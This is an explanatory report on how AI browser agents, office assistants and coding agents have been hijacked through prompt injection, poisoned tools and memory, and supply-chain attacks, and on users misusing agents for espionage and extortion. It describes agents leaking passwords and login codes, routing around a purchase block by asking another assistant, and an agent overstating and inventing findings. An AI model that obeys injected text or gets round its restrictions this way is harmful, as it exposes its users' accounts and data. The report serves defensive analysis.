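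These were demonstrations. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether the flaws remain. Many agentic browsers were also weeks or months behind on security updates for Chromium, the open-source browser they are built on. An attacker who hijacked the agent might therefore be able to exploit an ordinary browser flaw too.

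### Comet and the Reddit comment, 2025

Researchers staged the attacks on named products described below, and none of the published accounts identifies a real victim. *Agentic Browser Security*, an early account by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Brave, which makes a rival browser, published the account in August 2025.

The attack began with a Reddit comment containing instructions hidden from casual readers. To trigger the attack, the user only had to click the button that summarises the page. Comet's agent had access to the user's Perplexity account and to Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, then posted both as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the Perplexity account.

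Chaikin and Sahib say the attack worked because Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. Labelling the page text more clearly would have helped but, as the previous section explained, wouldn't have guaranteed safety. Comet also had far more access than it needed to summarise a Reddit thread, including access to the user's mailbox.

Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report within two days and released a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

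Brave soon found similar problems elsewhere. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the later findings showed an industry-wide risk, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. When Brave published more findings in October 2025, Willison couldn't tell from its post whether the vendors had fixed the problems. He wrote that he remained deeply sceptical of browser agents as a category, partly because such problems were so easy to demonstrate.

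### Comet and the calendar invitation, March 2026

On 3 March 2026, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, disclosed two more attacks on Comet. Both began with a calendar invitation that looked like a normal meeting. They were zero-click attacks, meaning that the victim only had to use the agent normally, in this case by asking Comet to deal with the invitation.

In the first attack, Comet's agent had access to files on the user's computer. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the agent read files and sent their contents to the attacker in under a minute. Comet produced internal safety warnings, but only after the agent had sent the data.

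The second attack reached 1Password, a password manager that keeps all of a user's logins in one vault. Perplexity had connected it to Comet in September 2025. In the setup Zenity tested, the 1Password extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and would sign the browser in to the vault automatically. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one case in which the agent sent the attacker a stored username and password, and another in which it changed the password of the 1Password account itself and sent the attacker the details needed to take it over. The user saw only that Comet had handled the meeting.

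1Password's encryption and login checks worked as designed. They protect a vault from outsiders, but the agent was already inside, using the owner's session. A second login factor would have kept the attacker out of the stolen account but wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading out passwords while the vault was open.

Zenity reported the 1Password attack to 1Password and Perplexity on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but in January 2026 it published an advisory and offered settings that turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before filling in a password. In February, Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let customers block it from sites they choose.

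Zenity (2026) announced that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem in the browser before publication. But in its technical account, Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of Perplexity's measures, because it works regardless of what the agent has read, and customers had to set it up themselves. 1Password's new protections were also off by default. Users who changed no settings relied mainly on Perplexity's better detection and extra confirmation requests.

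Perplexity added a firm block against the attack on local files. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, its researchers bypassed that block twice and reported both bypasses. Similarly, Perplexity's earlier fix for an attack reported by Brave stopped that attack but not a close variant of it.

### Six agents and a game, June 2026

Researchers at LayerX built a web page presented as a game and tested it on six AI browsers and browser extensions. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six failed, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension.

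The attack came through the page, and the agents had access to the test user's logged-in GitHub account. While playing the game, each agent copied login credentials from a private work area on GitHub and sent them to the attacker. The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had put there for the test. None of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules.

This attack combined an indirect prompt injection with a jailbreak, because the stranger also used the page to persuade the agents that their usual rules didn't apply. Greshake and colleagues had seen the same combination in Bing Chat in 2023. An agent that sets aside its rules while using a logged-in browser can give an attacker access to a company's code.

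According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic tried to fix it and failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond. Mascellino doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test shows that all six products could fail but not how reliably the attack worked.

### Black Hat, August 2026

Zenity presented a larger set of demonstrations at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They covered Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft Edge, as CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported.

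The Atlas case is perhaps the most informative, because OpenAI had taken precautions. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls it the most hardened agentic browser the team had tested. Atlas couldn't open files on the computer, blocked certain pages, and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. The attack came through a comment under a post on X. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a user who asks Atlas for something routine, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. Atlas was logged in to the user's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts, and in one demonstration it sent phishing messages to every WhatsApp contact.

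In the other, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's restrictions prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but Atlas asked Amazon's own shopping assistant, which was available on the page, to place the order, and the assistant did.

OpenAI received the report in January and acknowledged it. SecurityWeek reported that the problem remained unpatched in August and had no easy fix, because Atlas is meant to read web content and act on it across the user's accounts.

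Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome began with an email. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, Claude, which had access to the user's logged-in accounts, ran the attacker's code. The code copied the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having Claude pass on login codes from the mailbox. Before Zenity demonstrated this attack, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had singled out Claude's ability to run code in any page as especially dangerous, but they had no working injection. Zenity says its attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

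Zenity reported these findings in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed them as "informative". They too remained unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek.

Zenity's overview lists further demonstrations. Some reached developer software running on the user's computer. Others planted false entries in the browsing history, which the agent later treated as facts about the user.

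| Product | Entry point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Content the agent read | The attacker controlled the user's computer |
| Gemini in Chrome | Content the agent read | The attacker controlled the user's computer |
| Edge | Content the agent read | The agent corrupted a database |
| Gemini in Chrome | False browsing history | The agent deleted live servers in the user's cloud account |
| Edge | False browsing history | The user's real browsing history leaked |
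| Atlas | False browsing history | The attacker gained access to a private code repository |

The two Edge cases suggest that these products change quickly. In early February, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Edge's agent couldn't type into a page, which made it one of the safer products. By August, Zenity had used it to damage a database. Microsoft may have added abilities in between, or Zenity may have tested a different mode. Either way, a product that is safe because it can do little may become unsafe after an update.

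Demonstrations like these can easily end up in statistics as real attacks. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the Black Hat findings, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the WhatsApp messages as harm that had actually happened, even though it also describes the attack as a proof of concept. Counting such entries to estimate the number of victims will give too high a figure.

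### When the attacker is a browser extension

Some attacks on browser agents come from other extensions in the same browser, not from anything the agent reads. Examples include Manifold's findings on Claude for Chrome in July 2026 and the BragJack attack in September 2026. The flaw is in how the product trusts clicks and other extensions. If the product accepts a malicious extension's click as the user's own, the agent receives what looks like a genuine request from the user.

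To prevent these attacks, the vendor has to change how the product checks where a click or message came from. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't solve the problem, because the model hasn't mistaken a stranger's text for its user's instructions. The attacker also needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser, while the attacks on Comet needed only a Reddit comment or a calendar invitation.

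## How have office assistants and coding agents been hijacked?

A browser agent mostly works while its user has a browser open, on sites the user has logged in to. Office assistants and coding agents have more lasting access. An office assistant can search its user's mailbox and company files at any time. A coding agent can run commands on a developer's computer, which often holds passwords and keys to other systems. Some coding agents run unattended on servers and start work whenever a stranger files a bug report. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that a coding agent inherits the developer's privileges, loads plugins and files written by other people, and can act with little or no human review.

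Attackers sometimes reach these agents through a supply-chain attack instead of prompt injection. They tamper with software that victims later install from a source they trust. Some of these attacks then use an agent on the victim's computer, which makes them easy to confuse with prompt injection. But even a model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't stop someone from tampering with the software around it.

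### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, Copilot searches the emails and files the employee can open and puts relevant passages into the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could exploit this search by sending the employee a single email, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

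Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how the attack worked in *EchoLeak*. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that led its search to retrieve the email. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details from the employee's other material into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Copilot couldn't send email, but it still had all three parts of the lethal trifecta because its answers could contain links.

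Microsoft had protections at most of these stages, and the attack got past each of them.

| Stage | Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for prompt injections | It missed an email that resembled ordinary business correspondence |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Nothing kept outsiders' text apart from internal files | Both entered the same context |
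| Copilot writes its answer | A filter that removes links to outside websites | It didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| The employee's program displays the answer | A list of approved sites from which the program may load content | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on to the attacker |

The failure in the last row is the most surprising because a list of approved sites works the same way however the attacker words the email, whereas a classifier can miss an unfamiliar phrasing. The list failed because one of the approved services would fetch content from sites that weren't on it. If the list had worked, the attacker could have obtained the data only by getting the employee to click a link.

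Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and disclosed it on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, but only the researchers are known to have made it work. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

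*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) groups EchoLeak with ShadowLeak. Both were demonstrated on live services and combined a prompt injection with access to private data and an automatic outgoing request. ShadowLeak reportedly succeeded in every repeated test. Neither attack has confirmed victims.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outsiders' text more firmly from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. These options make the assistant safer, but it may then overlook an email from a customer.

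### One tool's description, another tool's data

Office and coding agents often get their access through MCP servers. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) warned that a tool's developer could attack an agent through the tool's description. It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers with susceptible products.

In a demonstration the same month, the security company connected an agent to two MCP servers. One was legitimate and gave access to the user's WhatsApp account, and the other offered a random fact of the day. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the fact tool was harmless at first, but its description later changed. The new description made the agent use the WhatsApp tool to send the user's messages to the attacker's phone number. According to Invariant Labs, an attacker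 could take the entire chat history this way.

The agent didn't have to call the fact tool, because the tool's description was already in the model's context, along with the WhatsApp tool's description. This is an indirect prompt injection by a stranger who wrote one of the agent's tools.

Asking the user for approval gives limited protection here. A user who read and approved the original description hasn't approved the later one. The attack also sends the messages through the WhatsApp tool, which the user has good reason to trust, so a confirmation request helps only if it shows the full text and the recipient. Matsuoka recommends showing users all the details of a tool call, and having authors sign descriptions so that nobody can change them unnoticed. He cautions that the experiments don't show how often attackers use this method.

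### Amazon Q and Nx, summer 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an extension to VS Code, a widely used editor. In July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the attacker used a credential in the extension's build system that gave more access than it should have.

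According to Matsuoka, the addition instructed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. The instruction never ran because of a syntax error, and AWS reported no changes to customers' systems. Matsuoka calls the incident a near miss because only the attacker's mistake protected customers.

This was a supply-chain attack with a prompt as its payload. The instruction came with the agent's own software, so the attacker didn't need to get the agent to read a hostile page or file. The code never ran, so we can't tell from this incident whether the agent would have followed the instruction.

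Other AWS advisories about Amazon Q are easier to classify as either prompt injection or ordinary software flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) describes prompt injections in which a malicious file could lead the agent to run commands without the user's confirmation. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a software flaw. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could run commands from the project's configuration files, whatever the model did.

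The attack on Nx did far more damage. Nx is a tool for building software that developers install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers had stolen the project's publishing credential through an "injection vulnerability" in a workflow on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. A workflow is a job that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a project. This one mishandled the title of a proposed code change. The flaw was not a prompt injection, because the attackers didn't have to mislead a language model.

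The packages searched developers' computers for credentials and posted what they found to public repositories under the victims' accounts. They also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and tried to run them with permission checks switched off to help find sensitive files. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub credentials and about 20,000 leaked files. We can't tell from these totals how much the agents contributed, because the malware also searched the computers itself.

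Matsuoka describes the agents as confused deputies, because the malware used their access to the developer's files. But the malware was already running on the developer's computer, and an agent has little way to detect whether the developer or another program started it. Training models to distrust web pages and emails would not help much against this kind of attack.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10894* rates the Nx compromise 9.6 for severity, only slightly above EchoLeak, which had no known victims. These scores rate how bad a flaw could be, so they are a poor guide to how much harm it did.

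### Agents that read strangers' bug reports

On GitHub, anyone with an account can usually post an issue (a bug report or request) in a public project. Some projects use AI agents to sort these issues. In December 2025, the security company Aikido described a type of flaw in which such an agent reads a stranger's text while it has access to the project's credentials. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Rein Daelman demonstrated the flaw on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An issue with hidden instructions led the agent to leak the repository's credentials for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google fixed the problem within four days.

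Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a similar workflow on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, Anthropic's Claude analysed it and could run commands while doing so. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on the server.

The agent had no publishing credentials and couldn't change Cline's source code. But its workflow shared storage with a nightly release job that had publishing credentials, so someone who controlled the agent could interfere with that job and steal them. The maintainers had apparently overlooked this indirect route.

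The researcher Adnan Khan, who described the flaw in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, got no reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active.

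On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimated 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package several times. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

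The damage seems to have been small. Cline says the added software, OpenClaw, was benign and that nobody took user data. But OpenClaw is an agent with wide access to the computer it runs on, and the attacker could just as easily have added something malicious.

The attack probably began with a prompt injection. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan saw failures in Cline's nightly release job that suggested tampering. Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it, and only presumes that the same person published the bad version two weeks later. The blog post that LWN quotes, however, states as fact that an injected issue title gave the attacker the credential.

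Nine months later, researchers found a comparable weakness at OpenAI, a much larger developer. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) began with a prompt injection in the workflow that OpenAI used to label issues for its coding agent, Codex. From there they worked toward a tampered release of Codex, escaping from a sandbox along the way. As with Cline, an attacker might have been able to use an issue-sorting agent to reach everyone who installs the product.

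### Mini Shai-Hulud and later cases, 2026

The most serious case after Cline was probably Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself) that appeared in May 2026. Matsuoka reports that it compromised about 323 npm packages and collected credentials from the computers that installed them. It also changed the configuration files of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and VS Code so that the malware ran again whenever a developer started a session or opened the project. It then looked for other projects on the same computer and did the same to them.

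SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a related worm, Miasma, which spread this technique across seven developer tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor.

The configuration files contained commands that the software around the model ran automatically, so neither the spread nor the theft depended on persuading a model. The malware used the coding agent mainly as a place to hide. Matsuoka concludes that someone has to inspect and rebuild the agent's configuration after such an attack, because clearing its conversations or switching to another model isn't enough.

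On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that the incident affected at most 5,000 users. The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote login. Cursor says the remote login setup would have failed on most Windows and macOS machines because it needed administrator privileges.

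An Anthropic employee said that the attacker had used access to Cursor's marketplace and nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems. By 2 November, neither company had explained how the tampered version ended up under Anthropic's verified account. This too was an ordinary supply-chain attack. Plugin4Shell, a flaw disclosed in September, exposed Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI to the same kind of attack. Trent explains that these agents never checked whether a plugin's code matched the version that reviewers had approved.

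The same account of the Cursor incident describes a real prompt injection attempt that Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Somebody had placed an instruction file for coding agents in the Downloads folder. Codex automatically reads such files in any trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The file contained instructions for Codex to change its settings, connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious package. Forever Security's product blocked the package before it was installed.

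When the researchers reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. A similar file they wrote for Claude Code got it to change its settings in about half of the tests. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow instruction files and websites have long been able to put files in the Downloads folder. That may be too generous to the vendors, since an agent could, for instance, ask before following an instruction file that its user has never seen.

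### Poisoned memory

Many agents also keep notes for later sessions, such as the user's preferences or decisions about a project. Greshake and colleagues showed with their test assistant that an attacker's text in such notes can keep influencing the agent after the original page or email is gone.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, University of Washington, 2026) tested how often Claude Code and Codex follow malicious rules planted in the files they use as memory. The researchers created files for a fictional software engineer, Jordan Kim, and planted one of three rules in the agent's memory. The first rule was to add code that reveals Kim's private login key, the second was to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded how often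 it did what the attacker wanted, with ten trials for each combination of test conditions.

| Model | Reveal the key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never revealed the key, but they usually installed the flawed package, perhaps because doing so looks like normal preparation for a programming task. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it had accepted the instruction as legitimate and just didn't carry it out. In one case it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

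These percentages are rough. Haiku revealed the key in 80% of trials here but in 60% of the first sessions of another experiment with the same set-up. The researchers also put each rule in a different file, so a difference between two columns could come from either the file or the rule.

In the other experiment, the agent did an attack-related task, then an unrelated one, then another attack-related one. Haiku revealed the key 60% of the time in the first session and 100% of the time in the last. Gadgil and colleagues think the rate rose because the first session had left the malicious code in the project, where it looked like accepted practice. An agent's own work can therefore make an attack more effective, even if nobody plants anything new.

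Models sometimes resisted an attack without removing the malicious rule from memory. Opus refused to reveal the key every time, but the rule was still in its memory at the end of every sequence. With the credit card, Opus told the user that the rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it, but usually left it in place. This is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't edit its user's files without permission, but it means the rule is still there if the user later switches to a weaker model. Both GPT models often replaced the rule about the key with a security rule.

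The study starts with the malicious text already in memory. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to get the agents to write it there themselves after reading outside content, but they tried this only in an early exploration, so a more determined attacker might do better. *MemHarmBench* (2026) therefore treats seeing an injection, keeping it in memory and acting on it later as separate outcomes.

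Attackers may not need the agent's help to get text into its memory. Gadgil and colleagues cite an earlier Cisco demonstration in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's memory, and the effects lasted across projects and restarts. Anthropic has since patched that vulnerability. Users also copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories and may adopt a malicious rule without reading it.

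An attack can also outlast the text that caused it. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* summarises a September 2026 study of research agents that modify themselves to score better on benchmarks. Roesner and Kohno showed that a poisoned benchmark could make such an agent prone to writing insecure code, which then appeared in unrelated tasks.

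### Comparing the cases

The worst confirmed damage in these cases came from supply-chain attacks that didn't begin with a prompt injection. Cline is the main exception if, as presumed, an injection there led to unwanted software on other people's computers. EchoLeak could have exposed much more sensitive data, but researchers found it first.

| Case | Entry point | What the attacker could reach | Actual harm | Prompt injection? |
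|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | An employee's mail and files | None known | Yes |
| WhatsApp demonstration, 2025 | A tool's description | The user's chat history | None, a demonstration | Yes |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A tampered extension | Local files and cloud resources | None, the code failed to run | A supply-chain attack carrying a prompt |
| Nx, August 2025 | Tampered packages | Developers' computers and their agents | Over 1,000 valid GitHub credentials and about 20,000 files leaked | No, malware tried to use the agents |
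| Cline, February 2026 | Probably a GitHub issue | The release system, indirectly | About 4,000 downloads with an unwanted agent | Probably, followed by a supply-chain attack |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Tampered packages | Developers' computers | Stolen credentials, about 323 packages compromised | No, malware hid in agent settings |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor, October 2026 | A tampered extension | Developers' computers | At most 5,000 users affected | No |
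| File in the Downloads folder, October 2026 | An instruction file | Codex's settings and commands | A security product blocked the package | Yes |
| University of Washington memory study, 2026 | A memory file | A fictional user's workspace | None, an experiment | Yes |

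## What happens when the user is the attacker?

In the attacks described so far, the agent's user was a victim, even when a web page presented as a game led the agent to break its usual rules. Other users want to cause harm with the agent, for example by having it break into a company's network, write spyware, or run hundreds of fake social media accounts. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, so these users need a jailbreak unless the agent complies without one.

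A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out as an agent. In conversation, the user usually has to describe the harmful project, and the model can judge the description. But the user can give the same project to an agent in pieces, many of which are ordinary IT work, such as listing the machines on a network or sorting a database. The user can also lie about the purpose. Companies hire people to attack their systems and find weak points, so falsely claiming to be one of those people can make the work look authorised, and the model usually can't check the claim.

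### Early tests of harmful requests

The *AgentHarm* benchmark (2024) tests how agents respond when their own users ask them to do something harmful. Each task requires several tool calls, and the tools are simple stand-ins for real ones, so a successful run hurts nobody. The score depends on both whether the agent agrees to try and how well it does the task, so an agent that agrees but does the task badly scores low. The benchmark's developers withheld 30% of the tasks to keep them out of later models' training data.

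Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without any jailbreak and 73% with a general-purpose jailbreak template. Mistral Large 2 did worse, with a harm score of 82.2% without a jailbreak, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

The same survey covers a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, who tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse them when operating a browser. On a set of harmful test tasks, the attack success rate for GPT-4o was 12% as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent when the user simply asked. The browser agent's rate rose to 100% when the researchers combined several jailbreaks. The model was the same in both settings, so its general knowledge of what is harmful can't explain the difference.

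Other researchers found smaller gaps in the same direction. Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them on its own. This figure overstates the harm because an agent that doesn't refuse a task may still fail to finish it. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average, and that the rate reached about 75% in projects with several files. But at most a third of the resulting malicious programs ran without further work.

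### What newer models refuse

The models in those studies are now old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results for four newer models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran the tests below without its additional production safeguards, so the results mostly reflect the models' training.

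For the coding test, Anthropic gave each model the standard Claude Code tools and ran 122 prompts ten times each. Half were malicious, such as requests for malware or for software that monitors someone without their consent. The other half were sensitive but permitted, such as requests to test a website for weaknesses. In the computer-use test, the agent could attempt 112 harmful tasks in a sandbox. These tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

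| Model | Refused malicious coding requests | Helped with permitted coding requests | Refused malicious computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.71% |

These models refuse most malicious requests, which GPT-4o did not do in 2024. The tasks and scoring differ too much to calculate the size of the improvement. Progress within the table is also not steady, since Mythos 5.1 does about as well as Mythos 5.

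Opus 5 refused the most computer-use tasks but the fewest malicious coding requests, so neither test can replace the other. Li and colleagues found a similar disagreement among four safety benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, prompt injection, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. They ranked twelve models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10. With only four benchmarks, they could have missed a weak agreement, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a model that refuses harmful requests will also resist prompt injection from a web page.

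The averages also don't show whether repeating a request would work. Mythos 5.1's 90.3% refusal rate could mean that it refuses each malicious prompt about nine times in ten, in which case a user who kept repeating a request would probably soon succeed. It could also mean that the model always refuses 55 of the 61 prompts and always accepts the other six. Repetition would then be useless, but some kinds of request would work every time.

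False claims of authority remain a weak point. In a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

Refusal training also leaves the underlying ability in place. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training and had it run two influence campaigns on simulated social media, one to discourage a candidate's voters and one to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The fully trained model refused to take part. A jailbreak that defeated those refusals might therefore give a user a model that is very capable of running such campaigns. However, Claude simulated the targets, so the scores don't show whether real people would have believed the campaigns' messages.

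### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, describes the actor slightly more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

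The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available security tools through MCP servers. They divided the work into small technical tasks and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

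Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, faster than a person could have typed them.

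That speed is good evidence that the process was automated. The estimate of 80% to 90% is harder to assess because Anthropic says only that it comes from the tempo, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. The estimate also describes effort rather than success, and most of the 30 or so targets don't appear among the confirmed break-ins.

The agent's own errors hindered the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may be getting smaller, since Anthropic found in 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

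Claude's training didn't stop the campaign, which Anthropic detected because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, but the attackers had already taken data from some victims.

Outsiders can verify little of this account. The report doesn't name the victims, and it omits the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies would need to search their own records. MITRE's entry matches Anthropic's description closely, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. The National (2026) quoted an X user who made a similar complaint about Anthropic's next major report, saying that the company keeps making claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without question.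 Anthropic also has something to gain from the story, because it argues in the same report that defenders now need Claude. But the company seems unlikely to have invented a story in which its own product helped break into government agencies.

### Espionage and extortion in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The best-documented case involves a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The company considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and with public reports linking it to a group known as Midnight Blizzard.

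GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its routes in included phishing emails and the companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels. The AI agents ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group stole emails from at least eight organisations, technical details of a drone's vision system from a manufacturer, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

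Normally, once security companies learn to detect a piece of malware, its makers have to spend time rewriting it. GTG-20006 had AI agents that monitored whether its malware was being detected and rebuilt it until it no longer was. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Readers can check more of this account than of the 2025 one, because Anthropic published technical indicators and Microsoft had already described the hotel attacks in its own report in July 2026. For how much of the work AI did, readers still mostly have to rely on Anthropic, since it holds the records of what the attackers asked Claude to do.

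Ordinary criminals have started working in much the same way as state-backed groups. Anthropic found several operators it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are.

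### What the provider can still do

Many of an agent's safety features protect its user. A coding agent may ask before running a risky command, and a sandbox limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. A user who is the attacker will approve the command and give the sandbox whatever access the attack needs. Human approval was part of the attack in the 2025 campaign, where an operator reviewed the agent's findings and authorised each escalation, just as a careful company might when supervising its own agents.

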